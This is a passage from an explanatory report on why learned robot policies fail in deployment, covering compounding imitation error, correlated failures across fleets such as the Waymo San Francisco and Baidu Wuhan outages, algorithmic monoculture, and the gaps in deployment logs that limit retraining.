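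The robot has to carry out the chunk, not just predict it. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability, chunking did very badly. In a shop, chunking also keeps the arm from responding to a shopper's hand until the chunk ends.

Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it into an action, so the amount and shape of their randomness can depend on the state. A simple case shows why this might help. Suppose a sideways offset x becomes either ρx or −ρx at each step, with ρ greater than 1, and the policy has no information about which sign applies. If it chooses the command ρx or −ρx with equal probability, half the time the command cancels the offset and the hand stays on the path. Otherwise the offset grows by a factor of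 2ρ. After ten steps, fewer than one run in a thousand is still off the path, but the offset in those runs has grown more than a thousandfold.

That is a bad trade-off if the rare run ends in broken glass. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that errors still compound under a broad class of random policies, though possibly much less. In their simulations, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and using action chunks improved it further. They call the evidence for complex policies preliminary.

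**Spread-out demonstrations** address the cause, which is that the recordings never show a recovery. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator's states are scattered widely enough around the path and the demonstrator keeps the machine stable. Zhang and colleagues produce this scatter by having a computer add a small random disturbance to each command before the motors carry it out, while recording the command the demonstrator intended. In the two-machine example, the demonstrator's response to the first sideways nudge would show which machine it was.

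With this method, the error grows at most in proportion to T, even on machines that are unstable when left alone. About half the recordings should be free of disturbances, since a policy trained only on disturbed ones learns the normal path less accurately. The labels should also be the undisturbed commands, because when Zhang and colleagues recorded the disturbed ones instead, large disturbances ruined the policy.

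The method needs only one round of data collection. On HalfCheetah it did about as well as DAgger, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated correction by an expert is unnecessary in theory. But their argument concerns small departures from the demonstrator's path, and small disturbances during data collection might never have left Mario pressed against an obstacle. They also warn that random disturbances may not suit tasks that require great dexterity.

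Discrete actions can avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, who trained policies to give the demonstrator's actions the highest possible probability. They measured the mismatch over whole jobs instead of single steps, and found that in some situations the length of a job then has no harmful effect. This helps models that choose words or chess moves. An engineer could make an arm's movements discrete by rounding them to a fixed set, but the rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially.

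### Which assumptions fit real robots

The assumption of stability fits some robots better than others. Many robot arms receive a target position for the hand, and a fast controller moves the hand towards it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes such arms stable in the sense that chunking requires. A walking robot is less stable, since it may fall over without corrections to its balance.

Even for an arm, the argument applies to the hand but not to the objects it touches. If the hand is nudged into a jar, it returns to its target, but the jar may fall and stay down. When the state includes the jars, the effect of a push no longer fades, and chunking cannot make the system recover. DAgger has the same weakness when u is large.

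Smoothness is a doubtful assumption wherever the robot makes contact with objects, because a millimetre can determine whether the hand touches a jar or misses it. This weakens the guarantee for disturbed demonstrations, which relies on smoothness. It weakens the exponential lower bound less, because that result shows that trouble can arise even in smooth systems.

Human demonstrators, however, are less consistent than the theory assumes. Their hands wobble, and they sometimes fumble and recover, so ordinary recordings probably contain some of the helpful variation. How much they contain has to be measured, and Simchowitz, Zhang and their colleagues ran their experiments only in simulation.

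The lower bound also concerns the hardest problem in a family constructed for the proof, and it does not show that a task like restocking a shelf is that hard. The best VLAs' high scores on LIBERO's unaltered tasks suggest that compounding error can be mild on short jobs in familiar scenes. The quadratic and exponential results are proved for particular problems, and the growth rate on any given deployed robot remains to be measured.

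### A policy that nobody corrects

If the operator releases the supermarket policy and nobody labels the states it reaches, demonstrations alone give no general guarantee better than the worst possible outcome, because the robot's movements are continuous. If its actions were discrete, εT² would still limit the damage. To be confident in the continuous policy, the operator would need something more, such as action chunking on a stable arm or demonstrations that include recoveries.

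Collecting more ordinary demonstrations may well lower ε. If ε falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of 100-step jobs that contain an error falls from about one in ten to one in a hundred. But the new recordings show no more leaning jars than the old ones, so the arm still hasn't learned what to do after it tips a jar, and the resulting failure may be just as bad as before.

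## How one error appears on many robots

The 500 supermarket arms share any flaw in their policy, but they may not all fail on the same day. The timing matters because an operator's staff can handle a few failures a day much more easily than hundreds at once.

### Common causes and the beta-factor model

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of several machines from one shared source. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it as having a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that links the components to that cause. For the arms, the cause might be a bad parameter file, and the coupling mechanism would be copying that file to every shop.

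The beta-factor model divides each machine's failure rate λ into βλ, for causes that affect every machine at once, and (1 − β)λ, for causes that affect only one. It became the default model after the international safety standard IEC 61508 included it, according to a literature review by Punnekkat's group at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Shorthill and colleagues adapted the model to software in digital control systems.

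If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping on a given day, the fleet averages one stop a day whatever the value of β. But the spread around that average varies greatly with β.

| β | Average stops per day | Standard deviation | How often a shared cause stops all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 | never |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 10 | one day in 10,000 (27 years) |
| 1 | 1 | about 32 | one day in 1,000 (2.7 years) |

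If robots fail independently, ten or more stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years, so a few technicians are enough. If all failures have a shared cause (β = 1), those technicians have nothing to do for years and then face 1,000 stopped robots at once.

The middle row is difficult for an operator because almost every day looks as if failures have independent causes. The shared failure has only about a 31% chance of occurring even once in ten years, so a good record over a few years gives little information about β.

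For n robots that each stop with a small probability p, the variance of the daily count is approximately

np × (1 + (n − 1)β)

If β is zero, the standard deviation as a share of the fleet shrinks as the fleet grows, but if β is above zero, it never falls below √(pβ), which is 1% of the fleet in the middle row. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result in a theory of software agents built on one model, where a bad model update is a common shock whose cost does not average out across the fleet.

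The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause stops either every machine or none, whereas real events often stop only some of them. β also depends on what else the robots have in common, such as the power supply, the weather and the people who help them, so it is not a fixed property of the software.

### Six routes from one source to many robots

One error spreads to many robots most directly through copied parameters. Every arm has the flaw as soon as it receives the parameter file, but it fails only in situations that trigger the flaw.

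The arms may also share maps and settings. Suppose an engineer enters a gripping force for glass that is ten times too high. Even a good policy would then crush jars in every shop. The remedy would be to correct the number, not to retrain the policy.

Bad behaviour can start on one arm and spread through training. For example, one arm might slide jars into place by pushing them against their neighbours, while the shelf's weight sensor records a success each time. If engineers train the next version to imitate successful jobs, the other 499 arms may learn the same habit. The habit spreads slowly this way because it can reach other arms only when engineers release a new version.

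An update sent to every robot at once can make them all fail, even if the new policy is good. The file may be corrupt, or the new software may not work with a camera driver that all the robots use. If the robots install such an update overnight, they fail together the next morning.

In cloud inference, the policy runs in a data centre, and the robots send it observations and receive actions. If the data centre or the network connection fails, every robot loses access to the policy, even though nothing is wrong with the policy or the robots.

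Finally, the robots may share a team of remote helpers. Each robot behaves sensibly when it stops and asks for help, but if too many ask at once, most of them wait. Testing one robot would not reveal this failure, because a single robot would get an answer immediately.

### The San Francisco power outage

The clearest public example of an overwhelmed help team is from December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

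The cars were designed to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and it waited until someone replied.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m.

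Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the Commission's definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that not all the stops involved dark signals, and that heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour may have caused some.

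A calculation with invented numbers shows how several quiet hours can turn into a jam. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so the team can answer 20 a minute. If each car asks once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive every minute, and about seven cars are waiting at any moment. Now suppose traffic signals go dark and each car asks once per half-hour of driving. The team cannot keep up, so the queue grows until only about 600 cars are still driving, which together send 20 requests a minute. The other 200 are stopped, and each waits about ten minutes for an answer. Doubling how often each car asks can therefore multiply the number of stopped cars by about 30.

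The city's account shows how the delays affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. If six were typical and the incidents were independent, only about one Saturday in 200,000 would have 20 or more. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. The city believes its count of disrupted buses and trains is far too low, because staff prioritized running the service over recording problems.

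Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both the remote assistance and the hotline. The power failure also reached Waymo's facilities, so the company had begun to bring cars back at about 3 p.m. The power failure therefore affected both the cars and the people meant to help them.

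In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That is right if we judge each car alone, since stopping to ask is a reasonable response to uncertainty. But the shared software also contributed, because it gave every car the same tendency to ask. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

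Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, published a commentary noting that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have to free them in a particular order. Such blocking can spread failures after the first cars stop. If each stopped car blocks q others on average, and q is below 1, one initial stop leads to 1/(1 − q) stops in all, which is two if q is 0.5 and ten if q is 0.9. If q is above 1, the jam can keep growing until there are no more nearby cars to block. Nobody has published a value of q for San Francisco.

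Waymo's corrections included an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a system for marking a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Because all cars in the region share the marking, it can help them all within moments, but marking the wrong region gives every car there the same wrong information.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger read on a screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan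 exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

Wuhan's police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and blamed a suspected system failure. The failures probably had a shared cause, since so many cars are unlikely to have each met an unusual traffic problem on the same evening. Tech Brew (2026) presents the event as evidence that centralised cloud systems are dangerous. A cloud failure would fit the facts, but so would a bad update or a lost network connection, and the police statement does not distinguish between them. The event is therefore good evidence that a large part of a fleet can stop together, but not evidence for any particular cause.

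The consequences went beyond Baidu. China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

Several robots can stop at once without sharing a flaw. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic in San Francisco. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam. Showing that the software was at fault would require evidence that it took the cars into the jam or kept them there when a competent driver would have got out.

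### The same flaw on different days

A flaw can also be present in every robot without causing a mass stoppage. Suppose all 1,000 robots drop jars of a certain unusual shape, and each robot encounters such a jar at random, about once every 1,000 days. The fleet then averages one failure a day with a standard deviation of about 1, just as it would if the causes were independent. An operator who looks only at the daily totals could mistake a single flaw for many local accidents. To find the common cause, someone has to compare what the robots were doing just before they failed.

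Now suppose a supplier sends the same jar to every shop on one Monday. All 1,000 robots encounter the trigger and fail that day, though their policy is no worse than before.

When the failures occur determines how many of them a correction can prevent. Suppose engineers need 14 days to notice the problem, correct the policy and release a new version. If the robots encounter the jar at random times, about 14 failures occur before the correction arrives, and the fleet avoids nearly all the rest. If they all encounter it on Monday, 1,000 failures occur before engineers have started on a correction.

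Waymo estimated that every recalled car had the defect behind its school bus violations, but a car could commit a violation only when it encountered a stopped school bus, so the violations accumulated over time. The defect came with a software release, which makes this a documented case of an update spreading a fault to a whole fleet.

Expanding a fleet to new cities can spread a flaw's triggers further apart. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep encountering situations their software isn't prepared for. A flaw may go unnoticed in one city for years until the same software encounters its trigger in another.

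### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists and philosophers study a more general version of this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They usually discuss it in the context of hiring and lending. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out an entire harvest if every field has the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that even without such a shock, a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, although it is more accurate for any single firm. Roughly, this is because firms that share an algorithm all overlook the same good applicants, whereas different algorithms make different mistakes, so one firm can hire an applicant whom another has overlooked.

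The older worry about a shock that hits everyone applies to the supermarket arms, but this theorem does not apply directly, because each arm has its own shelf and they do not compete for the same jars.

Using a different network may give little protection against shared errors if the training data are the same. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested how sharing parts of a machine learning system affects who gets bad outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad outcomes from every system. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. These tests did not involve robots, but they suggest that two policies trained on the same deployment logs may well fail on the same objects. Two operators who tune the same vision-language-action model differently may or may not see the same failures.

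### The case for a shared policy

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan (who also co-wrote the 2021 proof) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. For example, they argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many.

Similarly, the fleet of 1,000 robots averages one stop a day whatever the value of β. A shared policy is therefore worse if 1,000 stops at once do more harm than 1,000 stops spread over three years. If the only damage is broken jars, the harm is about the same either way. For robotaxis, simultaneous stops can do much more harm, because the stopped cars need the same helpers and block the same streets.

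Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm can make faults easier to detect and remove, since the outcomes depend directly on it. This advantage may be even greater for robots. After one arm drops an unusual jar, engineers can test the same policy on a similar arm, learn what the other 499 would probably do, and send one correction to every shop. With 500 separately trained policies, they would have to test and correct each one, and some might need different corrections.

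The advantage requires a correction that works. A bad correction spreads just as quickly through the same channel, and the robots then share the new error as well.

### Using several policies

An operator could reduce its exposure to a shared error by dividing the fleet among several policies. Suppose 1,000 robots are split equally among m policies, and each policy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping its whole group on a given day. The standard deviation of the number of robots stopped per day is then about 32/√m, which is 32 for one policy, 16 for four, and 10 for ten. With four policies, a single failure stops 250 robots instead of 1,000, but days on which at least one group stops are about four times as common.

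Because of the square root, each further reduction takes many more policies, and even this estimate assumes that the policies fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a 2020 review, reports that failures were still correlated across versions of software that developers had deliberately made diverse, and that this result held up in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. Some situations are probably hard for everyone who writes or trains a program.

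Fleets still have some room for useful variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have multiple equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. An operator might therefore find two policies that have the same average success rate but drop different jars. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one, which can do at least as well as using them separately, but they doubt whether this is practical. On a robot, the combined program would also be a new shared component that could have its own faults.

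Staged releases, in which a few robots receive a new version before the rest, are simpler. They limit the damage from a bad update if its effects appear while the first group is still small. They would have caught the problem with Waymo's confirmation requests only if the first group had encountered a large outage and included enough cars to overload the helpers.

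## What deployment logs leave out

The argument's third premise is that the arms' deployment logs lack the correction the supermarket policy needs when it fails in many shops, so retraining on those logs may not fix it. The logs can lack the correction for several reasons. An operator can fill some of these gaps from existing records, but others require collecting new data.

### The missing answer

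Suppose an arm reaches for a tall glass jar, catches the rim and knocks the jar over. The log contains the camera images, the commands and the weight sensor's readings, but not the commands the arm should have received. This makes the record nearly useless for imitation learning, which needs a target action for each image. Reinforcement learning can use the record but gets little from it, because a reward of 0 marks the job as a failure without showing which of its 100 commands were responsible or what the arm should have done instead.

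A failed job often includes steps the robot did correctly, however. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, which splits each job into skills and keeps every skill that succeeded. If the robot picks up a cup properly and then puts it in the wrong bin, the pick-up still becomes a training example. In simulation, Robo-COP completed 73.8% of its test jobs, compared with 64.8% without retraining. On three real tasks it completed 50.0%, compared with 38.3%, but the whole difference came from one task, where it succeeded in 14 of 20 tests instead of 7.

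This method can recover only steps the robot sometimes gets right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Robo-COP learns only skills that its policy or hand-written movements already show at least in part. If no arm has ever placed a tall jar safely, the method has no good step to keep.

### Actions that no robot tried

A log also has no outcomes for actions the robots never took. If every arm approaches tall jars from the side, nobody can look up what would have happened if one had approached from above.

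Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that a new policy would need. For an exact definition, let μ(s, a) be the share of logged steps in which an arm was in state s and took action a. Let d(s, a) be the share of steps in which the new policy would do the same. The log covers the new policy with constant C if

d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a) for every s and a.

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a bound of this form in its proofs. If the new policy would approach jars from above in 1% of its steps, and the logs contain that movement in 0.005% of theirs, then C must be at least 200. If the logs do not contain the movement at all, no value of C is large enough.

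*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, distinguishes two assumptions about coverage. All-policy coverage means the data include whatever any policy might do, so a learner can look for the best policy. With single-policy coverage, the data include only what one policy does, and the learner can aim only to do about as well as that policy.

A fleet's logs are closer to single-policy coverage. Five hundred copies of a policy encounter many more situations than one copy would, but they all act almost identically in the same situation. Enlarging the fleet therefore adds new situations much faster than it adds alternative actions.

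Offline reinforcement learning, which makes no new attempts, can go badly wrong on untried actions. Many methods train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For each logged step with reward r and next state s′, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum includes actions that nobody tried, for which the network's estimates are guesses. Suppose eight untried actions are each really worth 0.5, and the guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The guesses are right on average, but the highest of the eight will average about 0.78. Training uses the highest one. As *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains, the excess then spreads to the estimates for other states.

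A robot learning online would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but nothing corrects the error offline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an asymmetry in which exploration can make online learning unsafe, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed the effect on a simulated one-legged robot. A standard algorithm received a million steps recorded from a trained expert. The algorithm soon chose actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In another test, two learners used the same algorithm and data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial.

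The best answer to this problem is to keep the new policy close to the logged actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and no randomness, a learner restricted this way does at least as well as the policy that produced the log. It may do better by joining parts of different jobs. For example, one arm might grip a jar well but set it down hard, while another grips it badly but sets it down gently. If both jobs pass through the same state, the learner can combine the first arm's grip with the second arm's gentle placement.

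Other methods, called pessimistic, lower the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) analyses this approach and notes that datasets in practice often fail to meet the coverage assumptions of earlier theory. Pessimism stops a policy from pursuing rewards that exist only in its estimates, but it also steers the policy away from a correction that no arm has tried.

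### Judging a new policy from old logs

Engineers would also like to use the logs to test a new policy before releasing it. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to logged jobs in which the arm acted as the new policy probably would have. For n logged jobs with results R_i (1 for success, 0 for failure), the estimated success rate of the new policy is

V = (1/n) · Σ_i R_i · ∏_t π_new(a_t | o_t) / π_old(a_t | o_t)

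where the product runs over the steps of job i. The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. For any particular log, however, it can be far off, because each weight is a product of many ratios.

Suppose the old policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses left 61% of the time. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.22 for left and 0.78 for right. Under the old policy, this ratio averages 1, and its square averages about 1.05, which is called the second moment. If the steps are independent, the second moment of a whole job's weight is 1.05 raised to the number of steps. For a job of 200 steps, or 40 seconds at five actions a second, that is about 17,000.

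As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged jobs by this second moment gives the number of jobs run by the new policy that would be equally informative. By this rule, 17,000 logged jobs are about as informative as one job run by the new policy. More than half of the logged jobs get a weight below 0.01, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few jobs with very large weights.

The method works much better for short jobs and small changes. Over ten steps, the second moment is only about 1.6. If the new policy is so similar to the old one that the per-step figure is 1.001, the second moment is only about 1.2 after 200 steps. An engineer could therefore use the method to check a slight adjustment, but probably not a new way of approaching jars.

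If the old policy never took the new action, the logs contain no jobs to reweight. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that reweighting can still give poor estimates when the data lacks the actions the new policy is likely to take. Some policies always give the same output for the same input, and their logs contain very little information about any policy that would have acted differently.

### Outcomes cut off by an intervention

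When a shop worker stops an arm that is swinging towards a jar, the log ends there, so nobody knows whether the arm would have hit the jar.

Suppose workers stop a robot arm in 20 of 1,000 jobs, and five of the other jobs end in a breakage. If none of the stopped jobs would have ended in a breakage, the policy's breakage rate without the stops is 0.5%. If all of them would have, it is 2.5%. The next version has ten stops and eight breakages in 1,000 jobs, so its rate is between 0.8% and 1.8%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the logs whether the new version is better or worse.

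Excluding stopped jobs biases the sample toward easier ones, because people tend to stop a robot arm when a job looks dangerous. In a review of research on self-improving robots, *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. If the record omits interventions, successes that depended on human help look like the policy's own. They recommend that logs distinguish the action the policy proposed from the action the robot carried out.

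When a remote operator takes over and completes the job, the log records a correct action but not what would have happened if the policy had continued. This makes the log less useful for measuring how safe the policy is, though it usually helps with retraining. Engineers can sometimes estimate the missing outcome by simulating the policy from the moment of the intervention, if the simulator is accurate enough.

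### Failures that nobody notices

A log can also record a failure as a success, as when the shelf's weight sensor registers a crushed carton. Robo-COP had a similar problem when it used AI models to select training examples. One model judged each skill from the robot's program, its printed output and feedback on the job. It once accepted a grasp in which the gripper had closed on empty air above a cup, but a second model, which looked at video frames, rejected it.

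A few unnoticed failures can do a lot of damage if they are concentrated in one kind of job. Suppose the arms crush 40 of every 100 cartons of a flimsy new type, and the operator notices a third of these failures. The log then lists about 87 successes, including 27 crushed cartons. If engineers train the next version to imitate successful jobs, almost a third of its examples for this carton show the arm crushing it.

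An independent check is a good defence, but only against errors it can detect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one when they kept only the skills that both models accepted. A camera above the shelf, however, may not show a dent in the underside of a carton. Outsiders sometimes find problems missing from an operator's own records, as school districts did when they reported Waymo's cars passing stopped buses.

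### Causes that the sensors do not record

Even when someone notices a failure, the log may not contain its cause. If a bottle slips because of condensation, the recording can look nearly identical to one of a successful grasp, and an engineer may not know whether to change the policy, the gripper pads or the chiller. Calibration errors and other faults that don't show up on camera cause the same problem.

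Recordings are often enough for a diagnosis. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with *F4R*, a system that retrains robots on their own failures. They collected 80 recordings from eight tasks, and people labelled the stage and cause of each failure. An AI model given the recordings identified both correctly in 69 cases at the first attempt and in 74 within two attempts. Of the six it never resolved, four involved a slight shift in the camera and two a change in lighting. Such changes are visible, but an observer may have to compare the images with earlier ones to recognise them. The test also somewhat favoured automated diagnosis, because it used only failures to which people had assigned a cause. On a public collection of robot failures, the best model was right in nearly 70% of cases.

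Giving the policy a memory may help with hidden causes, because the policy could then infer from the bottle's last movement that the glass is wet. But memory can also make imitation learning worse.

### Misleading correlations

Causal confusion occurs when a policy that imitates a demonstrator relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of what causes that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from images of the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

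Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. Suppose the driver brakes once every 1,000 images and holds the brake for 20. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong on the first image of braking and on the first image after it. It matches the driver on 99.8% of the recorded images, but if it drives the car itself and starts with the light off, it never brakes.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Missing causes make causal confusion more likely. If the camera misses the hazard, for example, the light may be the best remaining clue in the log.

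de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the policy could observe. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed a number for that action on the screen. Policies with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to play well or never did. The paper also reports another group's experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy with a record of the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although the collision counts varied widely.

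Current vision-language-action models can make similar mistakes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, all three consistently picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. Only one part of the collection contained the Coke task, and a different part contained the spoon task.

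They then trained the VLA π0 further on recordings of a real arm doing one task, filmed from one camera position, and another task, filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the arm often ignored the instruction and did the task that went with the camera's view. It completed the right task in 20% of attempts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulation. With the views swapped, the baseline VLA never completed the task it was given. It scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far it did the task associated with the view instead. A new training method reduced that score to 0.05 and raised success to 58%. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites further work in which policies relied on irrelevant objects in the scene.

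In both experiments with swapped views, the researchers deliberately arranged the training data to mislead the policy. The experiments show that current models can learn such shortcuts, but not how often they do so from ordinary deployment logs. The spoon test is more worrying because nobody arranged its training data that way, though Xing and colleagues did not identify which features the policies relied on.

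A fleet's pooled logs could easily contain such correlations, because each shop has its own camera angle and its own range of products. Xing and colleagues derive how strongly camera views and tasks are linked when an engineer combines two equally large datasets that have no views or tasks in common. If views and tasks are independent within each dataset, the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

4 / (H + 4)

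where H is the total variety of views and tasks within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one view and one task, H is 0 and the link is 1, so the view reveals the task perfectly. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, H is 8 and the link is one third.

More varied data can make the problem worse if the variation is tied to particular tasks. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, one model's success fell to zero. Adding shops with different cameras and different stock might have a similar effect, although supermarkets sell many of the same products, which weakens the link between camera and stock.

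Misleading correlations can also make failures hard to diagnose. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulled a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background, and this correlation caused failures. A classifier trained to tell failed states from successful ones appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause. A second method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. After engineers rebalanced the existing data accordingly, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts.

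### Why a large log may contain few useful cases

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots works ten hours a day, and one failure mode occurs once per 100,000 operating hours. The fleet works 3.65 million hours a year, so the failure occurs about 36 times. If someone notices a third of the failures, that leaves about 12 known cases. If remote operators take over in a quarter of those, only three of the logs include a correct action.

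If each failure lasts 20 seconds, the 12 noticed cases take up about four minutes of the year's 3.65 million hours. Ordinary training counts every instant equally, so these cases have almost no influence on the policy. Engineers can give them more weight, but the policy may then learn incidental features of those 12 scenes, such as the colour of a shelf.

The fleet still helps, since a single robot working the same hours would encounter this failure about once every 27 years. The logs are therefore useful for discovering rare failures, even if they are a poor source of training examples for correcting them.

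### Filling the gaps

Reviewers can add some of the missing information by going through the recordings. They can mark the crushed cartons and, as in DAgger, add the action the arm should have taken. But they cannot determine how a stopped job would have ended or identify a cause that left no trace in the log.

A simulator can turn one recorded failure into thousands of practice attempts. F4R diagnoses the failure and builds a simulated copy of the scene. It then varies the conditions that seem to have caused the failure and adapts earlier successful demonstrations to the new scenes. F4R trains the policy first on the adapted runs that succeed and then by trial and error in the simulator.

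Yu and colleagues tested the results with a real arm on four tasks, including stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. They ran each task 20 times under conditions where the original policy had struggled.

| Training after the failures | Successes in 80 real attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Trial and error in the rebuilt scenes, without adapted demonstrations | 26 |
| One hour of new human demonstrations under the failure conditions | 57 |
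| Simulated practice with broad random changes | 62 |
| Adapted demonstrations in the rebuilt scenes, without trial and error | 67 |
| Adapted demonstrations, then trial and error in the rebuilt scenes | 72 |

Trial and error alone achieved little because, as Yu and colleagues explain, the original policy rarely found a successful movement to learn from. This supports the premise that a robot's records lack the answers needed to correct its failures. But most of the improvement came from adapting earlier successes, so part of the correction was already in the records. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the premise, that the records contain nothing useful for correcting a failure.

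The method depends on a correct diagnosis, because nobody can vary a cause in the simulator without first identifying it. It also depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. Across 24 policies, success in the rebuilt scenes had a correlation of 0.76 with success on the real arm, which is high enough to rank policies roughly but not to predict how often a particular one will fail.

Targeted collection means gathering new data for a specific gap. For example, the hour of human demonstrations in the table more than doubled the number of successes. Xing and colleagues also added recordings of a third object, filmed from both camera positions, to break the link between camera position and task. Success with the positions swapped rose from 20% to 75%, and the arm stopped doing the wrong task. Creating artificial images of each scene from the other position raised success to 55% without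 new recordings.

The supermarket operator could use the same approach by placing tall jars in front of a few arms and having people demonstrate how to handle them. If a person can perform the task through the robot, the demonstrations will show a way to do it, but not what would happen if the policy made movements of its own that it hasn't tried before. For wet bottles and thin glass, where simulated contact is least reliable, the operator can find that out only by letting a real arm try those movements.

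## Unsafe exploration on physical robots

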